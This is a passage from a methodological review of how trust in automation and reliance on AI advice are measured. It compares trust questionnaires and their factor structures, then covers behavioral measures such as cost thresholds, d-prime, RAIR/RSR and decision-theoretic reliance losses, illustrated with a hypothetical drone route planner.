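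Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites because the more closely participants associated a word with trust, the less closely they associated it with distrust (correlations of −0.95 to −0.96). This is good evidence about what the words mean, but weak evidence about operators' attitudes, because an operator could trust some parts of a system and distrust others.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of the question in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, the published version of the experiment in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two short videos, one of an automated vehicle and one of a chatbot. Each person saw one system behave well and the other badly. The good vehicle drove safely through a city, and the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The bad chatbot made elementary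 mistakes, such as stating that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

A single-factor model fitted the answers poorly (CFI 0.887, RMSEA 0.157). A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better (CFI 0.952, RMSEA 0.103), but still not especially well, since its RMSEA was well above the conventional cutoff of 0.06 that Scharowski and colleagues adopted. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, much more weakly than Jian's words did. Positive feelings correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17), while negative feelings correlated more strongly with distrust (0.46) than with trust (−0.32).

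Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to average the five distrust items without reversing them, average the seven trust items separately, and never combine the two scores. But they acknowledge another explanation for their result. All the distrust items describe something bad and nearly all the trust items describe something good, and people often respond differently to negative and positive statements whatever the topic. Researchers have found spurious factors of this kind in questionnaires about usability and the appearance of websites. Scharowski and colleagues reply that there are independent theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. Those reasons make the distinction worth taking seriously, but they do not show that these 12 items measure it.

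A better test would add items such as "I am not confident in the planner", which is negatively worded but expresses only a lack of trust, not distrust. If people answered it as they answer "I am wary of the planner", wording would be the likelier explanation. If their answers were the opposite of those to "I am confident in the planner", the case for a separate distrust factor would be stronger.

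*Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) combined six US Army Research Laboratory studies in which participants worked with an autonomous agent to identify targets in a simulated environment, rather than watching a video. The 503 completed questionnaires, from 91 people, again showed two factors. With the distrust items reverse-scored, the factors correlated at 0.56 across all the questionnaires, and at 0.69 when each person contributed only one.

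Wright and colleagues also removed questionnaires as contradictory when people gave the same rating to most of the trust and distrust items. Someone who answers 6 to everything is probably not reading the questions, and many such answers would make trust and distrust look more independent than they are. But an operator who sincerely trusted and distrusted the agent to the same degree would give the same answers, and researchers can't tell the two cases apart from the questionnaire alone. Removing the sincere operators makes trust and distrust look more like opposites.

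Wright and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment to show what separate scores could add. In the experiment, 20 people used four versions of an agent, which differed in how much of its reasoning and learning the agent showed. In the fourth version, participants had to fill in missing parts of the agent's reasoning.

| | Reasoning hidden | Reasoning shown | Reasoning and learning shown | Participant completes the reasoning |
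|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.67 | 4.97 | 5.16 | 4.50 |
| Distrust | 2.42 | 2.23 | 2.14 | 2.55 |

Trust was significantly lower in the fourth version than in the second and third when the questionnaire was scored as a single total. When trust and distrust were scored separately, the drop in trust from the third version to the fourth was only marginally significant, and distrust did not change reliably. Wright and colleagues emphasize that the gap between trust and distrust varied significantly across versions, but a single dimension would also produce this result, since trust should fall whenever distrust rises. The trust and distrust averages in the table move in opposite directions every time.

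Another of their results gives more support to treating trust and distrust as two dimensions. In all four versions, participants who thought the agent had made more errors tended to have lower trust scores, but perceived errors correlated significantly with distrust in only one. With 20 people, though, a moderate correlation can easily miss significance, and two correlations don't necessarily differ just because only one is significant.

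McGrath and colleagues defend a single score, even though their own analysis also produced two factors. They argue that the items must measure something similar because the scale's internal consistency is so high, and that the two factors may be an artifact of negative wording or may both reflect a broader attitude of trust. The first argument is weak because a scale with two distinct groups of items can still have a high alpha. Their confirmatory analysis also compared only two-factor models, so it did not show that one factor fits acceptably. Their better evidence is that the single score responded strongly to changes in a system's performance and integrity.

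It makes sense for an evaluator to calculate both scores, which requires no extra questions. If one score falls as the other rises, as happened in the Army experiment, the evaluator loses little by also reporting the total, which readers can compare with older studies. If both rise, or only one changes, the total is misleading and the evaluator should find out what operators were thinking of when they answered.

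### Why results from different scales cannot simply be pooled

Two questionnaires with "trust" in their names may measure different things. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared the Jian and Chancey scales by reanalyzing four flight simulator experiments in which 129 students completed both scales after working with an imperfect alarm system. Because each student completed the scales several times, the researchers used a multilevel analysis, which separates differences between people from changes within one person.

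The items on each scale formed the expected factors, which were performance, process and purpose for the Chancey scale and trust and distrust for the Jian scale. But the two scales were only weakly related. Jian's trust factor predicted all three Chancey factors to a small or medium degree, and its distrust factor predicted none. Yamani and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use the Jian scale to test arguments based on Lee and See's theory.

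The choice of scale changed what some of the experiments seemed to show. In one, students who handled three tasks at once rated their trust higher than students who had only two on the Jian scale, but not on the Chancey scale. In another, a heavier workload affected trust on the Chancey scale but not on the Jian scale.

These participants were students using a simple alarm system. Other pairs of scales agree much better. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, for example, Jian trust scores correlated at 0.85 with scores on the STS-AD and its general version. Evaluators therefore need evidence about the particular scales they want to combine.

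Two trust questionnaires can give different results even after the results are converted to a common unit. Researchers who pool studies often divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, so that they can compare results from a seven-point and a ten-point scale. In McGrath and colleagues' third experiment, trust scores for good and bad performance differed by 1.6 standard deviations on the full Jian scale and 2.1 on the S-TIAS, although everyone had read the same scenarios. Some of that gap may be chance, since only about 90 people completed each version. But if the numbers came from separate studies of two displays, a reader might conclude that the display tested with the S-TIAS had increased trust more.

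Pooling trust scores from different studies is safer when the studies used the same items, wording and scoring. If they did not, an evaluator can give both questionnaires to one group of operators and check how closely the scores agree, or can summarize the studies in words and name the scale used for each result.

### What goes wrong when evaluators change the items

Studies that name the same scale may have used different questions. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the validated trust questionnaires they use. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers the Jian scale, warns that changing the components of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it. *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction* (Akyurt, 2026) records whether each of 63 recent studies used all of a scale's items and whether it adapted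 them.

Dropping items can change the score even when nobody's opinion changes. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the safe vehicle averaged 4.10 on the trust items and 2.90 on the distrust items. Their average across all 12 items, with distrust reversed, would be 4.52. An evaluator who left out the distrust items because they seemed hostile would report 4.10. For the unsafe vehicle, the full scale would give 2.47 and the trust items alone 2.06. The gap between the vehicles is almost the same either way, so the shortened scale would work for comparing them within the study. But it would make both vehicles look about 0.4 points less trusted than in a study that used the full scale.

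Evaluators have the best reason to drop the item "I am familiar with the system." In McGrath and colleagues' first two experiments, it correlated with the rest of the scale at only 0.33 to 0.39. Wright and colleagues also found that it fitted poorly and suggested rewording or removing it. The item is especially misleading when trust is measured repeatedly. If an operator's familiarity rises from 2 to 6 over a month and nothing else changes, the 12-item average rises by a third of a point, which could look like growing trust. Evaluators can keep the item to preserve the standard score and also report the average without it.

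Rewording a questionnaire item can be harmless, or it can change what the item measures. Scharowski and colleagues and McGrath and colleagues each replaced "system" with a more specific term and still found the two groups of items that earlier researchers had found with the original wording. Replacing "The system is deceptive" with "The planner makes mistakes" does change the meaning, because an honest planner can make mistakes. The new item is about performance, so the evidence for the original item no longer applies to it.

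Added items also cause problems. In 2019, Körber published a 19-item questionnaire about trust in automation. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), two of the items were added after all the analysis was complete, so the analysis doesn't support them. An evaluator who needs an extra question should put it after the validated scale and score it separately. After any change to the questionnaire, the evaluator should report the exact items and, if the sample is large enough, repeat the factor analysis.

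### Whether scores may be averaged and subtracted

Almost every result so far depends on averaging ratings, which assumes that the steps between ratings are equal. Kohn and colleagues describe such ratings as ordinal, which means they rank levels of trust without fixing the distances between them. A 6 indicates more trust than a 5, but the step from 5 to 6 may not equal the step from 2 to 3. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, all steps are equal, so differences can be compared.

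If the steps between ratings represent unequal differences in trust, the average rating can move in the opposite direction from trust. Suppose two operators both rate an old display 4, and then one rates a new display 2 and the other rates it 7. The average rises from 4 to 4.5. But the fall from 4 to 2 may represent a serious loss of trust, while the rise from 4 to 7 may represent only a little more enthusiasm from someone who was already content. In that case, trust has fallen overall. This problem doesn't arise if every operator rates the new display higher, because trust and the average then both rise, whatever the size of the steps.

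An evaluator can therefore check a difference in averages by looking at the individual ratings or by running a statistical test that uses only the order of the scores. Scharowski and colleagues compared their groups with an analysis of variance, which uses averages, and then with Wilcoxon rank sum tests, which use ranks. Both methods supported the same conclusions. When the two disagree, the result probably depends on a few extreme ratings or on the assumption that the steps between ratings are equal.

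Subtracting trust scores requires more caution than averaging them. An operator who goes from 6 to 7 has reached the top of the scale, so their one-point gain may reflect a larger change in trust than another operator's two-point gain. Ratios are meaningless, because a score of 6 does not represent twice as much trust as a score of 3. An evaluator also cannot measure overtrust by subtracting a planner's success rate from a trust score, because the two are on different scales.

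### Whether any score is high enough

None of the scales in the table has a defensible general target score. Managers who commission an evaluation often want one, such as an average of at least 5 out of 7. Gutzwiller and colleagues observe that people routinely treat trust as a goal when they assess technology.

Whether a system meets a minimum trust score depends on the questionnaire. In McGrath and colleagues' third experiment, the bad phone-plan assistant scored 3.45 on the full Jian scale and 2.66 on the S-TIAS, so it would have met a minimum of 3 only on the full scale. The lukewarm operator described earlier, who answered 4 to every trust item, would score 5.25 on the full scale and so meet a target of 5.

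*How Much Trust is Enough?* reports that the Human-Computer Trust Scale is only partly equivalent across countries, so a cutoff derived in one country may be wrong in another.

The right amount of trust depends on the system, so a score of 6 may be good for one planner and worrying for another. Requiring a minimum score also gives developers a reason to make a system look better than it is. They could meet the target by polishing the display without fixing the planner's errors.

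An evaluator can set score limits for a particular system by comparing operators' scores with a record of their decisions. Suppose operators who score below 3 on the S-TIAS reject half of the planner's sound routes, and those who score above 6 accept most of its bad ones. A score outside this range would then be a reason to offer an operator further training. These limits would apply only to that planner under similar conditions. If a software update removed most of the bad routes, a score above 6 might be appropriate.

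### Which scale to use

The evaluator should start from the decision that the scores will inform. If the evaluator cannot name a score that would change a decision about the interface or the training, there is little point in collecting the scores. The evaluator should then look for evidence from similar operators, systems and tasks, which may rule out a scale that otherwise seems suitable.

For a one-off comparison, such as an old display against a new one, the full Jian scale is a reasonable choice if the evaluator wants to relate the results to earlier research. Its twelve items take a minute or two at the end of a session. The evaluator should use the original items, score trust and distrust separately, and decide before collecting data which score will be the main result. If comparison with earlier research does not matter, the clearer theoretical basis of the STS is a reason to choose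 it instead. When comparing separate groups of operators, the evaluator should add the PTT-A as a baseline.

The S-TIAS is the best-supported short questionnaire for repeated measurement. The evaluator should use it in every session, because switching from the full scale partway through would itself change the scores. A longer questionnaire at the beginning and end can add detail that the three S-TIAS items leave out.

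The STS-AD is better than a general scale for measuring trust in a driving situation. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, the safe and unsafe vehicles differed by about 2.8 standard deviations on the STS-AD and about 1.6 on the Jian trust items. A driver may trust a car on the motorway but not at a crosswalk, so the evaluator should give the STS-AD after each situation of interest and not average the scores across situations.

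An evaluator diagnosing an interface needs subscales that point to different repairs. The STS and the Chancey scale can show whether operators doubt a planner's results, its methods or its suitability for the job. TOAST is useful when the evaluator suspects that operators do not know what the planner can and cannot do, although its understanding subscale records only how well they feel they understand it. Körber's questionnaire includes an item on whether the state of the system was clear. If operators rate that item low but the planner's performance high, the evaluator should look first at how the display shows what the planner is doing.

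## Judging operators' decisions against the system's actual performance

A questionnaire can show that operators doubt a route planner, but an evaluator has to compare their decisions with a benchmark to find out whether they reject the routes they should. To set the benchmark, the evaluator measures how often the system is right in each condition and how often operators are right without it, then estimates how serious each kind of error is.

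### Measuring the system and the unaided operator

A system's average reliability can hide large differences between conditions. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) asked 98 students to identify ships through a simulated submarine periscope with help from an automated adviser. The adviser was right in half the cases overall, but every time in clear weather, half the time in haze and never in fog. A benchmark of 50 percent would have greatly understated its reliability in clear weather and overstated it in fog. The evaluator should therefore measure reliability separately for each condition that operators can recognize, such as calm and gusty wind.

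The benchmark should also reflect the cases that operators saw. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave each of 418 people in the UK one of five sets of 15 skin images with an AI system's assessments. They compared people's trust ratings with the system's accuracy on the set they saw. The set explained much more of the variation in the results than what the researchers had told people about the system beforehand.

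Researchers sometimes deliberately choose unusually hard test cases. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to identify fake hotel reviews with help from an AI system that was 86 percent accurate overall. They chose equal numbers of reviews that the system had classified correctly and incorrectly, so the benchmark for their test was the system's 50 percent accuracy on those reviews.

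Before measuring a system's reliability, an evaluator has to decide what counts as right. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people completed 120 missions, choosing between two uninhabited vehicles in each with advice from a program called the Recommender. The program sometimes made a mistake in its calculations but still recommended the better vehicle. The researchers counted those missions as automation failures, so their reliability figures of 65 and 90 percent understate how often accepting the recommendation was the right choice. To judge operators' decisions to accept the advice, an evaluator needs to know how often the program recommended the better vehicle.

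For a route planner, the evaluator might define a sound route as one that clears the terrain by 50 meters in a simulation with the recorded wind. This is better than judging the route by the outcome of the flight, because a drone will sometimes complete a bad route by luck.

Rejecting advice helps only if operators can find something better, so their unaided performance matters. Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare aided with unaided performance, because participants worked without the Recommender only during 20 training missions. An evaluator can avoid this problem by giving operators a comparable set of cases without advice, and varying whether they do that set first or last so that practice does not favor either set. The most useful measure is operators' unaided performance on the cases the system gets wrong. For example, operators who use the same outdated map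 as the planner may reject a bad route and then choose another bad one.

### How reliable advice must be before an operator should accept it

Suppose a recommendation has probability *p* of being right. Let C<sub>A</sub> be the cost of wrong acceptance, which is how much worse it is to accept a wrong recommendation than to reject it. Let C<sub>R</sub> be the cost of wrong rejection, which is how much worse it is to reject a right recommendation than to accept it. The expected cost of accepting is (1 − p)C<sub>A</sub>, and the expected cost of rejecting is pC<sub>R</sub>. Accepting is better when

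(1 − p)C<sub>A</sub> < pC<sub>R</sub>

which rearranges to

p > C<sub>A</sub> / (C<sub>A</sub> + C<sub>R</sub>)

If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5, and the operator should accept any advice that is more likely right than wrong.

In the drone case, suppose that losing the aircraft counts as 10 units of harm and the delay from planning a route by hand counts as 1. Accepting a bad route causes 10 units of harm and rejecting it causes 1, so C<sub>A</sub> is 10 − 1 = 9. Rejecting a sound route causes 1 unit and accepting it causes none, so C<sub>R</sub> is 1. The threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9.

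If 80 percent of the planner's routes are sound and operators cannot tell which, accepting every route leads to an average loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 units per flight. Rejecting every route loses only 1 unit per flight, so operators should reject them all, even though most are sound. An evaluator who counted each rejected sound route as disuse would be criticizing operators for a sensible policy.

This calculation assumes that operators always find a sound route by hand. Suppose their own route is bad on 30 percent of the flights where the planner's route is bad, and on 10 percent of the flights where it is sound. The expected loss from rejecting a bad route is now 1 + 3 = 4 units, so C<sub>A</sub> falls to 6. The expected loss from rejecting a sound route is 1 + 1 = 2 units, so C<sub>R</sub> rises to 2. The threshold drops to 6 / 8 = 0.75, and operators should now accept this planner's routes,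 which they should have rejected before.

The rule uses the probability that the system is right in the case at hand, given what the operator can see. If the planner is right on 95 percent of calm flights and 50 percent of gusty ones, and two thirds of flights are calm, its overall reliability is still 80 percent. With a threshold of 0.9, operators who know the wind should accept its routes in calm air and reject them in gusts. Schemmer and colleagues similarly distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to spot, from random errors, which have no pattern. When all errors are random, the best policy is to accept all of the system's recommendations or none of them.

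Evaluators rarely know the costs exactly, so they should test a range. If a lost drone costs 5 units, the threshold with perfect manual planning is 0.8, and if it costs 20 units, the threshold is 0.95. The people responsible for the operation should agree on the range before the evaluator sees any results, because an evaluator who has seen them could choose costs that make either of two interfaces look better.

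### Recording what operators do

The simplest behavioral measure is the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that operators follow. Delegation is how much of a task operators hand over, such as the share of flying time they spend on autopilot. Intervention is how often they take back control or override an action in progress.

Interventions are hard to score because they prevent the outcome that would have shown whether they were necessary. If a driver brakes before an automated car does, nobody knows whether the car would have stopped. In a simulator, the evaluator can find out by replaying the same situation without the intervention.

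Response time is the time from when the advice appears until the operator decides. Very fast acceptance may mean the operator did not check the advice, but it may also mean the case was easy or the display was clear. The evaluator should report times for right and wrong decisions separately. Gegoff and colleagues reported times only for correct decisions, so their averages cannot show whether people rushed the decisions they got wrong.

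The word "compliance" has two meanings in this literature. In research on AI advice, it often means following a recommendation of any kind. In research on alarms, it means acting when an alarm sounds, while "reliance" means carrying on as normal when the alarm is silent.

None of these measures shows whether operators made good decisions. An acceptance rate of 80 percent could come from operators who accept every sound route or from operators who choose at random.

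### Hit rate, correct rejection rate and d-prime

The evaluator separates the cases where the system was right from those where it was wrong. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct advice that operators accept. The false acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong advice that they accept. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that they reject, which equals 1 − F.

Authors sometimes define these terms differently. Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit only when participants both accepted the right vehicle and correctly judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate, so their hit rates are not comparable with rates based on acceptance alone.

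Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell faint signals from noise, turns H and F into two further measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how good it is. Right advice tends to look better than wrong advice, but the impressions overlap. The measure d′, or d-prime, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong advice, in standard deviations. A higher d′ means that operators are better at telling right advice from wrong, and 0 means that they cannot tell at all. The operator accepts any recommendation that looks better than some cutoff. The criterion, c, is the position of that cutoff, measured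 from the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means that the operator generally leans towards accepting recommendations.

Suppose a planner is right in 96 of 120 cases, a reliability of 80 percent. Operators accept 86 right recommendations and 16 wrong ones with interface A, and 82 right ones and 6 wrong ones with interface B.

For A, H is 86/96, or 0.896, and F is 16/24, or 0.667. The z values are 1.26 and 0.43, so d′ is about 0.83 and c is about −0.84. For B, H is 82/96, or 0.854, and F is 6/24, or 0.25. The z values are 1.05 and −0.67, so d′ is about 1.73 and c is about −0.19.

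| | Interface A | Interface B | Always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 85% | 73% | 100% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 85% | 100% |
| Correct rejection rate | 33% | 75% | 0% |
| d′ | 0.83 | 1.73 | Not defined |
| c | −0.84 | −0.19 | Not defined |
| Joint accuracy | 78% | 83% | 80% |
| Total cost, with error costs of 9 and 1 | 154 | 68 | 216 |

Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right. If rejecting wrong advice always yields the right choice, we can add the correct advice accepted to the wrong advice rejected. Operators with interface A then make 86 + 8 = 94 right decisions out of 120, and those with B make 82 + 18 = 100. A's acceptance rate of 85 percent is closer to the planner's reliability than B's 73 percent, but operators with A make fewer right decisions than those with B, and fewer than if they had accepted all the planner's advice.

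The difference between the interfaces is larger when errors are weighted by cost. With A, 16 wrong acceptances at 9 units each and 10 wrong rejections at 1 unit each cost 154 units in total. With B, 6 wrong acceptances and 14 wrong rejections cost 68. Rejecting everything would cost 96, so at these costs interface A is worse than having no planner, and B is better.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, explain why accepting a system's advice as often as it is right does not ensure good decisions. If a system is right 70 percent of the time and people accept 70 percent of its advice, their accuracy on two-option decisions can be anything from 40 to 100 percent, depending on which advice they accept. If they cannot tell right advice from wrong, their accuracy will average 58 percent, below the 70 percent they would get by always accepting.

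They also show that, for a system with reliability *r* above 50 percent, people who accept less than 2*r* − 1 of its advice cannot outperform it. With the planner that is 80 percent reliable, operators who accept fewer than 60 percent of its routes will be less accurate than the planner alone, however well they choose which ones to accept.

Joint accuracy can also be misleading on its own, because it rises when people simply accept more advice from a system that is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice increased the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode 40.0 percent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them,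 so the gain is not evidence that explanations helped people detect mistakes.

### Is the operators' readiness to accept about right?

A higher d′ is always better if nothing else changes, but the best value of c depends on how often the system is right and what errors cost. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, the best cutoff is

c = (1 / d′) × ln[(1 − r)C<sub>A</sub> / (rC<sub>R</sub>)]

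where *r* is the system's reliability and ln is the natural logarithm. This is the same cost rule as before, applied to the operator's impression of each case.

For interface B, with equal costs, the best cutoff c is ln(0.25) / 1.73, or about −0.80. The operators' c is −0.19, so they reject too often. With the best cutoff, they would be right in about 87 percent of cases rather than 83 percent. But if wrong acceptance costs nine times as much as wrong rejection, the best c is about 0.47, and the same operators accept too often. Using that cutoff would reduce their total cost from 68 to about 53 units.

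The evaluator could try to move c by explaining to operators the consequences of each kind of error or by showing them the planner's record. Raising d′ requires information that helps them tell sound routes from bad ones, such as the age of the map.

All these measures require enough cases of wrong advice. Each person in Gegoff and colleagues' high-reliability group saw at most 12 wrong recommendations, so a single decision could change that person's correct rejection rate by 8 percentage points or more. If an operator rejects every wrong recommendation, F is 0 and d′ has no finite value. Evaluators commonly correct for this by adding 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases, for both right and wrong advice. They cannot calculate d′ for a condition in which the system is never wrong, such as clear weather for Carter and colleagues' adviser.

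Evaluators can get more data by including extra faults, which works if operators do not notice the change. But operators who see a planner fail every third time may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Testing more operators on a realistic mix of cases avoids this problem but costs more.

### Asking operators to decide twice

When an operator accepts a sound route recommended by the planner, the recommendation may have changed the operator's mind or may only have matched what they would have chosen anyway. To tell which, the evaluator can ask the operator for a decision before the advice appears and again afterward. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system.

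Schemmer and colleagues use it to define two measures. Both leave out cases where the first decision already agreed with the advice.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which people switched to the right advice, out of all cases where their first decision was wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which people kept their own right answer, out of all cases where their first decision was right and the advice was wrong.

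Suppose an operator's first choice is wrong in 40 cases where the planner is right, and the operator switches to the planner's choice in 30 of them. RAIR is 30/40, or 75 percent. If the operator's first choice is right in 20 cases where the planner is wrong, and the operator keeps it in 12 of them, RSR is 12/20, or 60 percent.

RAIR and RSR need to be interpreted together. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who received advice without explanations had a RAIR of 29.6 percent and an RSR of 71.9 percent. They therefore switched to wrong advice in 28.1 percent of cases, almost as often as they switched to right advice. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but people could have produced both figures by keeping their first answer about 70 percent of the time without judging the advice. With explanations, they switched to right advice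 in 38.9 percent of cases and to wrong advice in 30.6 percent, which is at least some sign that they could tell right advice from wrong.

Asking operators to decide both before and after they see the system's advice can change their behavior. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer, and that in many real tasks people don't decide independently before seeing the advice. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that making people commit to a judgment first reduces overreliance. An operator with twenty seconds to approve a route may not have time to decide twice.

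An evaluator who wants to know how operators will behave at work should therefore present the advice as they will see it there. Unaided decisions can come from a separate group or separate sessions. They show how often operators would have been right alone, but not whether the advice changed a particular decision. The two-decision design, in which operators decide before seeing the advice and again afterward, is better for finding out why an interface fails, for instance whether operators abandon their own good routes or never consider the planner's.

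### Rival definitions of appropriate reliance

Studies that report "appropriate reliance" may have measured different things. In April 2026, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found three competing definitions. Ten studies used what the review calls the traditional view, in which people should accept right advice and reject wrong advice, whatever they thought beforehand. Ten used the appropriateness view, which uses relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). The other two used the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues, which concerns whether the technology's influence on people is beneficial or harmful.

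The review shows how each view classifies the same decisions. Four of its eight combinations are enough to show the problem:

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
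| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

In the first row, the operator corrects a mistake by taking good advice. This counts as appropriate under one view and as over-reliance under another, although it is a good result under both. In the third row, the planner proposes the same bad route the operator had already chosen. This counts as over-reliance under the traditional view, but the appropriateness view excludes it because the operator would have been wrong without the planner too.

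Even measures with the same name can have different formulas. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) defines over-reliance as the number of wrong final decisions made with wrong advice, divided by the number of cases with wrong advice. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's review counts only the cases where people changed a right first decision to a wrong one because of the advice, and divides that by the number of cases where the first decision and the advice disagreed.

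Suppose a planner gives 24 wrong recommendations. The operator's first decision is wrong in 6 of these cases and stays wrong. It is right in the other 18, but in 6 of those the operator switches to the planner's bad route. The operator's first decision also differs from the planner's advice in 42 cases where the advice is right. The first formula divides the 12 wrong final decisions by the 24 wrong recommendations, so over-reliance is 50 percent. The second formula divides the 6 switches to a bad route by the 60 cases where the first decision differed from the advice, so over-reliance is 10 percent.

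Raees and Papangelis call for standard measures and find that researchers study over-reliance more than under-reliance. Until researchers agree on a standard, an evaluator should publish the number of cases for every combination of first decision, advice and final decision, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer. Where operators decide only once, the evaluator can instead publish four counts: right advice accepted, right advice rejected, wrong advice accepted and wrong advice rejected.

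### Separating too much reliance from reliance at the wrong times

The results for Interface A in the earlier example suggest both under-reliance and over-reliance. Its operators were less accurate than the planner, so they would have done better by accepting more of its advice. But 16 of their 26 errors came from accepting wrong advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies this contradiction in published research and proposes a way to resolve it.

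They define the reliance level as how often people follow the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. They then compare four payoffs:

- R<sub>0</sub>, the baseline, is what people would earn by always following whichever is better on average, the AI or the unaided human.
- R, the benchmark, is what an ideal decision-maker would earn by choosing between the two recommendations case by case, using all the available information.
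- R<sub>m</sub> is what an ideal decision-maker would earn if they had to follow the AI as often as the real participants did, but could choose the best occasions.
- P is what the participants actually earned.

The difference R − R<sub>0</sub> is the most that people could gain by combining their own judgment with the AI's. Guo and colleagues measure two losses as fractions of it:

Reliance loss = (R − R<sub>m</sub>) / (R − R<sub>0</sub>)

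Discrimination loss = (R<sub>m</sub> − P) / (R − R<sub>0</sub>)

Suppose every right decision is worth the same, the planner alone is right 80 percent of the time, operators alone do worse, and an ideal decision-maker could reach 95 percent. An ideal decision-maker who relied on the planner as often as the operators with interface A could still reach 93 percent, but those operators reach 78 percent. As fractions of the 15-point gap between the planner alone and the ideal, their reliance loss is 2/15, or 0.13, and their discrimination loss is 15/15, or 1. Telling them to trust the planner more, or to trust it less, would therefore achieve little, and they need a display that helps them recognize bad routes.

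Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations did not help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on.

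In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little by considering people's answers as well as the AI's. An evaluator can calculate this gain from pilot data to check that a planned test gives operators a real chance to improve on the system.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique. A program that searches past data for the best decision in each case can memorize which recommendations turned out right, setting a standard that nobody could meet. Guo and colleagues treat such an estimate as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases, find the best decision for each group, and check the result on held-out data. An evaluator of a route planner could similarly group flights by wind and terrain.

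### When there is no known right answer

Every measure so far requires the evaluator to know which decisions were right or what each outcome was worth. Benk and Sokol argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (October 2026) that researchers often apply the idea of calibrated trust to decisions where nobody knows either.

Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The recommendation was correct, but Benk and Sokol argue that this is little help in judging whether the hiker decided well. The hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

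Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, in which people can list the options and possible outcomes, from large-world problems, in which some options, outcomes or even goals are unknown. They argue that calibration presupposes a known right answer, a stable standard for judging the system and a fixed set of options and goals. In large-world problems, a system may also change what its users want, and so change the standard by which they judge it. Benk and Sokol say that Guo and colleagues' framework works well because, and only when, someone has already settled what the decision problem is.

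This objection is weaker for the hiker than for cases where people cannot agree on the payoffs or have not thought of all the options. The tool compared distances when the hiker cared about safety, but an evaluator could correct that by including injuries in the payoffs and estimating how likely they are on each path. Decision theorists also judge a choice by what the person could have known at the time, so one bad outcome does not make the choice wrong.

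The framework of Guo and colleagues suits operator tasks with settled goals and checkable answers, such as identifying a ship, responding to a collision alarm or choosing between two routes for a given cargo. Gegoff and colleagues' task also fits, but only because the researchers gave participants exact weights for each mission, so anyone can calculate which vehicle is better. One set of weights was 20 percent for travel time and 40 percent each for fuel use and the risk of discovery.

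A commander in the field may have no such weights, or may change them as the situation changes. Benk and Sokol's objection applies to such tasks. After an earthquake, an operator might have to decide whether drones should deliver medicine to a village or search for survivors. Reasonable people could disagree about the choice even afterward, and the best option might be one the software never proposed, such as asking a neighboring district for more aircraft. A hit rate for these decisions would mostly measure how often operators agreed with whoever decided which answers were correct.

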